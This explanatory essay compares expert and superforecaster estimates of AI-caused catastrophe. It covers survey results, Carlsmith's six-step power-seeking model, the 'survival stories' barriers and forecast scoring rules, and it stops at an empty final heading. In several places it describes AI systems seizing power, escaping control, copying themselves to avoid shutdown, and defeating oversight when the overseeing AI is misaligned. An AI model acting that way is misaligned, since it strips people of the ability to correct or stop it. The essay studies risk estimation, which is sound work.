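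Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within a five-year period, under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

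People who work on existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, give higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in that field, asked attendees before the event for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The question covered every cause, not just AI. In LEAP's rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. If the same share held for the summit's attendees, their median for AI alone would be about 17%.

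The largest sample dates from autumn 2023, when 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part in the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed the 1,321 answers to compare them with those of language models. The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70%.

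In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists debated one another and made forecasts from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

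Other studies used different wordings or respondents. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* because they disagreed about AI risk.

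| Respondents | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Median, with spread where published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Same | 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk (Kestin and Soares) | March 2026 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% before the talk, 60–80% after |
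| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | None | 25% (all answers: 5–95%) |
| 272 AI experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | No new safety measures | 21.5% (mean) |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | 5% (middle 90%: 0–70%) |
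| 22 forecasters and experts in two camps | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | None | 20% for the concerned, 0.12% for the sceptics |
| 29 AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | None | 3% (most answers: 0.1% to near 100%) |
| 88 superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Same | 2100 | None | 0.38% (highest answer 100 billion times the lowest above zero) |

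The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so journalists can truthfully report either figure. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean far above the median. The half of the researchers at or below the median can contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. "The typical AI researcher says 5%" is a fair summary, but it leaves out a large group who think the danger is several times greater.

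### From LeCun to Yudkowsky

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who now runs the company AMI Labs, is the best-known sceptic. He regards any figure as a wild guess, but considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in 5 million, in a 2021 questionnaire that required a number.

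At the other end, Scribner reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.99%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, at over 95%. Yudkowsky's best-known claim, the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, is conditional: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who fully agreed with that claim but saw only a 30% chance of anyone building it would put the risk at 30%.

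In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at over 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post but then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which cuts the deadline from ten years to about four. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

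Other mid-range estimates cover more than extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In August 2026, Hinton repeated his estimate of 10 to 20% and called such estimates a "wild guess" and a "gut feeling". A month later he told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

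Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his view twice in November 2026. He opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of a takeover within those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require any deaths.

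In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano said that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers go full speed ahead. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reduced the remark to a single figure in the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Taken literally, Christiano's phrase fits any risk above about 3%, since 3% is roughly three times 1% and a third of 10%.

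Lists of individual estimates usually omit the outcome and time period each number refers to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Christiano's figure as 46%, in a list that follows a survey result about extinction. Christiano published that number in 2023 as his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that most people would die within those ten years at 20%.

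### What the wording explains

The size of the effect of wording can be estimated from cases where similar people answered more than one version of a question.

Estimates can vary greatly with the definition of the outcome. LEAP's median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, but gave the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 only 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. The higher threshold therefore lowers the estimate at least twelvefold. The difference is smaller among outcomes that people would usually call doom. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, four times their figure for extinction. The superforecasters gave 2.13% to the same death toll and 0.38% to extinction, a ratio of between five and six.

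Disempowerment is harder to define than death. One of the summit's attendees put human extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, though not necessarily a bad future. Another would not call a future disempowerment if the preferences humans would hold on reflection still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind were left. These two could expect the same future and still give different estimates of disempowerment.

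The choice of deadline affects the estimates most when the deadline is short. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction at 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. The last figure is 150 times the first but less than three times the second. In the 2023 survey of researchers, those given a version of the question with a 100-year limit gave a mean of 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, not far below the 16.2% with no limit.

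Estimates also depend on the conditions assumed. The LEAP experts' estimate for 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, gives a worked example in which the probability of catastrophe is 75% if companies develop AI at full speed and 40% if they must first make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses both numbers to calculate how fast companies could safely proceed.

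If the effects multiply, a factor of four for the definition, nearly three for a deadline of 2100 instead of 2050, and five for the pace of progress combine to a factor of more than fifty. The same person could consistently give 0.2% for extinction by 2050 if progress is slow, and 10% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. Published without their definitions, the two numbers would look like a serious dispute. The combined factor is rough because its components come from different groups of people, but it is large enough to account for most of the differences between the survey medians.

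### One question, many answers

Differences in wording cannot explain all of the disagreement. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered the same question, and at least one in twenty answered 0% while at least one in twenty answered 70% or more.

The tournament's answers were even further apart as ratios. Leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of superforecasters and experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between about one in a million and 37%. The top of that range is nearly 400,000 times the bottom, whereas differences in wording produced a factor of about fifty. Much of the larger ratio comes from differences between very small probabilities. A superforecaster who says one in a million and another who says one in a trillion would both be astonished by an AI extinction, and neither would change their plans because of the risk, so the disagreement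 that matters is between them and the people near 37%.

The AI experts' estimate of 3% is only about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, so knowing which group someone belongs to helps fairly little in predicting their estimate.

The participants also had months to clear up misunderstandings. They wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others, yet few changed their minds. The 2023 collaboration focused on AI and still ended with one camp at 20% and the other at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Both camps were forecasting the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, so the gap came from their beliefs about AI and the world.

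### Who answers

The summit's organisers, the researchers of 2023, and Kestin and Soares at Harvard all described the outcome in almost the same way. The median estimate was 5% for AI researchers, 25% for existential-risk specialists and around 50% for the Harvard audience before the talk. The conditions and dates differ, and AI advanced a great deal between 2023 and 2026, but the most obvious difference is how people came to be in each sample. People rarely make a career of preventing a disaster they consider impossible, and the audience for a talk by the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is not a random sample of Boston.

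The talk raised the Harvard median to the 60–80% band. Kestin and Soares found that 60% of those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. A survey taken after a persuasive speech partly measures the effect of the speech.

Selection probably also affected the 2022 tournament. Its AI experts put the chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%. Four years later, with AI far more capable, LEAP's experts gave a lower median for the same outcome and deadline, even assuming rapid progress. The two panels contained different people, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which regards AI as one of the main threats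 to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists also dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of these problems by inviting everyone who has published at certain conferences, but most of those invited don't reply. In the 2022 round of the researcher survey, 17% replied, and their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction was 5%. At least half of those who replied, or about 8.5% of those invited, therefore gave 5% or more. Depending on how the other 83% would have answered, the share of all invited researchers who would give 5% or more could be anywhere from 8.5% to about 90%. Worried people may be more willing to reply, which would make the published median too high.

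The bias could also run the other way, because people who expect AI to end in disaster may avoid building it, leaving less worried people to publish at AI conferences. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations.

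Some sceptics, such as LeCun, are missing from the data because they refuse to give a number. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls extinction "pretty unlikely" and the chance of an AI-caused disaster on the scale of Covid "fairly high", but gives a number for neither. Narayanan and Kapoor object to forecasting AI extinction for policymakers at all. Surveys have covered people who work on existential risk, but apparently none has covered its sceptics as a group. Those sceptics might give very low estimates. Thorstad's estimate of one in 5 million astonished many readers who worry about AI risk, but it would not have put him among the most sceptical tenth of the tournament's superforecasters.

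## Why do informed people arrive at such different numbers?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so people often estimate the risk by breaking a catastrophe into steps. They judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, then multiply the probabilities. Engineers do the same arithmetic in a fault tree, but they can test how often a pump or valve fails, whereas every number in an AI estimate is someone's degree of belief. Two people who agree on the steps can still reach final probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred, and the choice of steps also affects the result.

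### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of this kind is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI was to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He focused on what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

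Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own probabilities for the same steps, and twelve agreed to publish theirs. They included Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, and the sceptical philosopher David Thorstad. In 2023, 21 superforecasters answered the same questions. Each figure below assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

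| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 30% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
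| Some of those in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall probability | 5% | 0.4% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Carlsmith gave the fifth step only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than the defeat of humanity. He expected smaller disasters to provoke recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, which might be enough to prevent a larger one. When he tried low and high guesses for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood. In May 2022, a year after he published the report, he raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

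The twelve reviewers' totals ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares). Six of the twelve were between 0.4% and 9%. Thorstad's total is so low mainly because he gave low probabilities to two steps, the difficulty of building safe systems and the disempowerment of humanity. If he had given each of them 40%, as Carlsmith did, his total would have been about 0.7%.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps. Multiplied together, their medians for those steps come to 42%, twice his 21%. For the last three steps, their medians come to 0.5%, against his 25%. They thought dangerous AI was likely to be built, but they had far more confidence that people would contain it. (Multiplying medians is only a rough guide to a group's opinion. All six of theirs multiply to 0.2%, yet their median overall answer was 1%.)

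### How moderate differences multiply

Someone who gives each of six steps a 40% chance arrives at 0.4⁶, or 0.4%, while someone who gives each step a 90% chance arrives at 0.9⁶, or 53%. A 2.25-fold difference at each step becomes a difference of about 130-fold in the final estimate.

The differences often don't cancel across steps, because the same person is high or low throughout. Kokotajlo's figure is above Carlsmith's on all six steps, and Garfinkel's is never above Carlsmith's.

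A likely reason is that people's general picture of what AI is affects their answers to several questions at once. Severin Field found signs of this in a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that fears of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that could escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. An expert who sees AI as a tool has a reason to give low probabilities to all three of Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth steps. The pattern is only a tendency, since Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. Only a tenth of the people he contacted replied.

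Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also produce an answer that is too low. Carlsmith discusses several reasons, one of which is that people estimating a later step find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened. Suppose Ann thinks it equally likely that controlling AI will prove easy or hard. If it is easy, each of three steps towards disaster has a 10% chance, and if it is hard, each has a 90% chance. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³. Once the first step has happened, control has probably turned out to be hard, so Ann should give the second step an 82% chance and, if that happens too, the third 89%.

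The number of steps in the argument matters too. Someone who never gives any step more than 90% can put the probability of catastrophe at 53% at most if the argument has six steps, and at 12% if it has twenty. Soares reached his 77% with three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%. But Carlsmith warns that using few steps can hide how many things have to happen.

A catastrophe could also occur without all six steps. For example, someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for other routes. Kokotajlo made a much larger adjustment, from the 44% product of his six figures to an overall estimate of 65%.

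### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask what could save humanity. They describe four barriers:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that means to destroy them.

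Humanity survives if at least one of the four barriers holds. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that each later one fails once those before it have failed. If each of these chances is 50%, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each is 90%, it is 66%, and if each is 10%, it is 0.01%.

The three philosophers conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Suppose someone is 80% sure that scientific barriers or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. To estimate the total risk at below 5%, they must also be more than 75% sure that humanity would survive if AI did become that powerful. The philosophers think this much confidence is hard to justify because of the obstacles to controlling such systems.

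Their question differs from Carlsmith's in ways that raise the answer. It covers the next few thousand years instead of the period to 2070, and it counts a drastic, lasting fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as failure to survive. The longer period alone could account for a large difference. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 4% over 44 years and 95% over 3,000 years.

Several philosophers published replies. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objected that AI and people could have conflicting goals without AI destroying humanity, just as countries with conflicting interests usually don't destroy one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that countries deter one another because they are roughly equal in power, whereas people might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI.

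Vredenburgh doubts that the first barrier would be enough. A financial crisis can happen without any single bank causing it, because years of shrinking reserves leave the whole system vulnerable to a shock. Widespread use of AI could weaken political, economic and military institutions in the same way, so humanity might still be in danger even if AI stopped improving. The three philosophers answer that such AI would already count as extremely powerful if it could cause extinction over centuries. This answer preserves their definition but makes the first barrier harder to rely on, because progress would have to halt before AI reached that point.

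*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines the 50% figures, which a person might choose because they have no idea whether each barrier will hold. But people would probably use AI to oversee other AI, and those methods would fail if the overseeing AI had the wrong goals. If half of all oversight methods depend on well-behaved AI, the chance that oversight works after the third barrier has failed drops from 50% to 25%, and the risk of destruction rises by half, to 9.4%. If a third of the methods depend on well-behaved AI and another third on a ban, the risk rises to 10.4%.

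Grossi then adds a fifth barrier for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If it has a 50% chance of holding, it cuts the original 6.25% risk to 3.1%. If there are four such ways instead of one, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. The same professed ignorance can therefore lead to estimates from 0.39% to 10.4%, depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. Grossi concludes that no single number or range is justified, because no one can estimate the chance of an unknown way to survive.

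This is a good reason not to use 50% to represent ignorance. It is a weaker objection to someone who has a specific reason for each figure, although that person must still guess at what the list leaves out.

Grossi also points out that the barriers can interfere with one another. Suppose an accident leads to a ban on AI research, but somebody builds a very powerful system anyway. The ban may have stalled research on how to control AI, leaving people less prepared than they would have been without it. Giving each barrier a single probability of failure leaves out this effect unless the estimator has considered how the earlier barriers failed.

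### What happens to the futures nobody lists

Carlsmith's method and the survival stories both multiply the chances of several things that must all happen before a catastrophe, and any of Carlsmith's steps can be turned into a survival story by supposing that it fails. They differ in how they treat futures they do not describe. Carlsmith's method in effect counts a future as safe if catastrophe happens in a way he did not describe. The survival stories count every future in which all four barriers fail as a disaster, even if humanity would have survived in some other way.

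Dung therefore treats a list of ways to be destroyed as a lower bound on the risk, and a list of ways to survive as an upper bound. The four barriers may miss some ways to survive, such as a world where many powerful AIs, none of them friendly to humanity, prevent one another from taking over. Dung recommends using both methods together. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one estimate would have to be wrong.

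Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list. But the comparison assumes what is in dispute. People know why guests miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen how a society fares alongside extremely powerful AI.

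Dung's bounds also depend on accurate probabilities. A list of ways humanity could be destroyed gives a true lower bound only if nobody has overestimated how likely the steps are. Combining the two methods accounts for possibilities left off a list, but doesn't correct bad estimates for the ones on it.

Some people who are very worried about AI object to both structures. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Soares argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) makes a related point by applying the "Anna Karenina principle", that there is one way to succeed and there are many ways to fail, to giving AI the right goals. If humanity survives only when six things all go right, and each has a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 98.4%. If catastrophe instead needs six things to happen, each with a 50% chance,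 its probability is 1.6%.

The correct structure varies from case to case. An aircraft with three hydraulic systems is safe if any one of them works, but a parachute jump is safe only if the jumper packs the parachute properly, opens it in time and lands well. Which of these AI resembles depends on whether a mistake in building a powerful system could be corrected afterwards. People who expect many chances to correct mistakes tend to think catastrophe would require a long chain of events, while those who expect only one chance tend to think survival would.

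### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to work out why they disagreed. By the end of the collaboration, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

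*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The worried group started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.10%. Neither moved very far in eight weeks of discussion, and a gap of about 20 percentage points remained. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their estimates. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

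The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the researchers calculated that the answer to even one of the best questions would, on average, close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap. The worried group most wanted to know about progress in research on controlling AI's goals, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power.

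Bayes' rule helps explain why a single answer would change estimates so little. Evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not would raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to only 1.2%. To reach 20%, the sceptic would need evidence that is about 200 times as likely.

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Some of this agreement arises because the outcome is broader than an existential catastrophe, but timing also matters. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future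 was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many of the sceptics, then, think that advanced AI could be harmful but that people will have centuries to adapt to it.

### Evidence, normal expectations and the burden of proof

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025, suggests that the two sides don't disagree mainly about present facts, where better information would help. The researchers used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for where each pair first diverged.

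About 40% of those points were claims about cause and effect, and 26% were forecasts. Another 19% were claims about present facts, although such claims made up 39% of the premises in the arguments. Only 11% were differences in values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

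Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and language models did the sorting, though two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. Koçak and colleagues sort premises into definitions, facts, forecasts, causes and values. They have no category for what a person expects before hearing any argument, so a disagreement about what normally happens may be recorded as one about forecasts or causes.

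Rosenberg and colleagues found a disagreement of that kind. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. The sceptics also distrusted predictions based on long theoretical arguments, and wanted to see AI behave dangerously before they changed their minds.

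One reader suggested in a comment on the study that the worried group relies on long arguments because it has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. On this view, the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues designed their survival stories partly to shift that burden, so that sceptics have to explain how humanity will survive.

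A burden of proof is useful in court, where a judge has to rule for somebody even if the evidence is weak, but it cannot determine how probable someone should think a catastrophe is. A lack of proof does not justify a probability near zero when what is unproven is that AI will be catastrophic, or one near 100% when what is unproven is that people can control it. Dung is right that neither side can treat its own view as the default.

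The remaining dispute is mostly about the normal course of events, which is the reference class problem again. Sceptics compare advanced AI to the many new technologies that humanity has survived, while the worried group compares it to encounters between a more intelligent species and a less intelligent one. Advanced AI would belong to both classes, and they lead to very different estimates of the danger.

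## Can forecasting records or events so far show whose estimate is right?

Eight weeks of argument barely moved the two camps. Another way to choose between them is to check who has forecast better in the past, or whether events since they gave their estimates have gone as one side expected. Weather forecasters and airlines learn a great deal from such checks, but the checks are weak for AI catastrophe, mainly because nothing comparable has happened often enough to test anyone on it.

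### Scoring a forecaster

Researchers usually sum up a forecaster's record with one of two scores. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0. The same forecast scores ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it stays dry.

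Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. If an event's true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The term *q*(1 − *q*) does not depend on her forecast. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for her error, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*.

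Some scores lack this property. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) examined one that seismologists borrowed from gambling, which compares each forecast with a reference forecast. One example assumed a true earthquake probability of 0.1% and a reference forecast five times too high. Over 10,000 observations, a forecast three times too low scored better than the correct one in a third of cases, and the correct one almost never scored better.

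Even proper scores reveal little about very small probabilities. Suppose Ann gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and Ben gives it one in a million:

| | Ann (1%) | Ben (one in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if nothing happens | 0.0001 | 0.000000000001 |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic score if nothing happens | −0.01 | −0.000001 |
| Logarithmic score if it happens | −4.6 | −13.8 |

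If Ben is right, Ann's error worsens her Brier score by 0.0001. Saying 60% about a fair coin would worsen it by 0.01, a hundred times as much. The logarithmic score separates Ann and Ben more clearly, at least if the catastrophe happens, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. If the catastrophe happened, a forecaster who had said zero would score minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset.

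Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how results on ordinary questions can outweigh skill on rare events. In their hypothetical contest, half the questions are about events with an even chance of happening and half are about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the others, and averages 0.125 on the Brier score, where lower is better. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but is moderately good on the even-chance questions, and wins with an average of about 0.1.

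### How many forecasts it would take

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always states the true probability. G does the same except that she never goes below 1%, so she overestimates the probability of every rarer event, perhaps by orders of magnitude. They estimate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G by the logarithmic score, and a trillion by the Brier score.

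They assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so F and G differ on only one event in a hundred. On those events G loses an average of about 0.0025 by the logarithmic score and 0.00003 by the Brier score. Averaged over all events, her losses are a hundred times smaller. Luck, meanwhile, typically moves the score of a single forecast by about 0.5 on the logarithmic score and 0.2 on the Brier score, and it averages out only with the square root of the number of forecasts. If G's floor is ε, the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, those are 10⁸ and 10¹². (These figures leave out constant factors, which would raise the first to about 2 billion.)

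The numbers are so large partly because Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G forecast different events, so each score depends heavily on which events the forecaster happened to get. If both forecast the same events, most of this luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough by either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, so a contest limited to such events could be much shorter.

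Small disagreements remain hard to settle even then. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% on the same 10,000 observations. When 0.1% was correct, the data were too weak to decide between them 79% of the time by the Brier score and 70% by the logarithmic score. But Ann and Ben differ by a factor of 10,000. If Ann gave 1% and Ben gave one in a million to each of 300 independent events, and none happened, the rule of three would be enough to reject Ann's figure.

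The main obstacle is that there aren't 300 events like an AI catastrophe to test forecasts against. Ann and Ben can only be tested on other things, such as earthquakes or elections, and their skill may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record would not be a good reason to believe that prediction. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw skilled forecasters as a partial substitute for specialists, but weren't sure that general skill would make up for missing technical knowledge of AI.

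Molly Hickman, who analysed data from the 2022 tournament and later worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that records on nearer-term questions still matter. She argued that someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress is a poor judge of whether AI is all hype, and that forecasts commit people to changing their minds. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. A worried person puts them at 10% and 80%. If the attack happens, the worried person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe rises only to 10.2%, while the sceptic has to revise theirs a great deal.

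Hickman has the sceptic's estimate rise to one in 1,000, which is higher than the laws of probability allow. When an event that someone thought 1% likely happens, it can raise any of their other credences at most a hundredfold, here to one in 10,000. So even an attack that the worried person thought 80 times as likely as the sceptic did would leave their estimates of catastrophe a thousandfold apart.

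### The tournament, three years later

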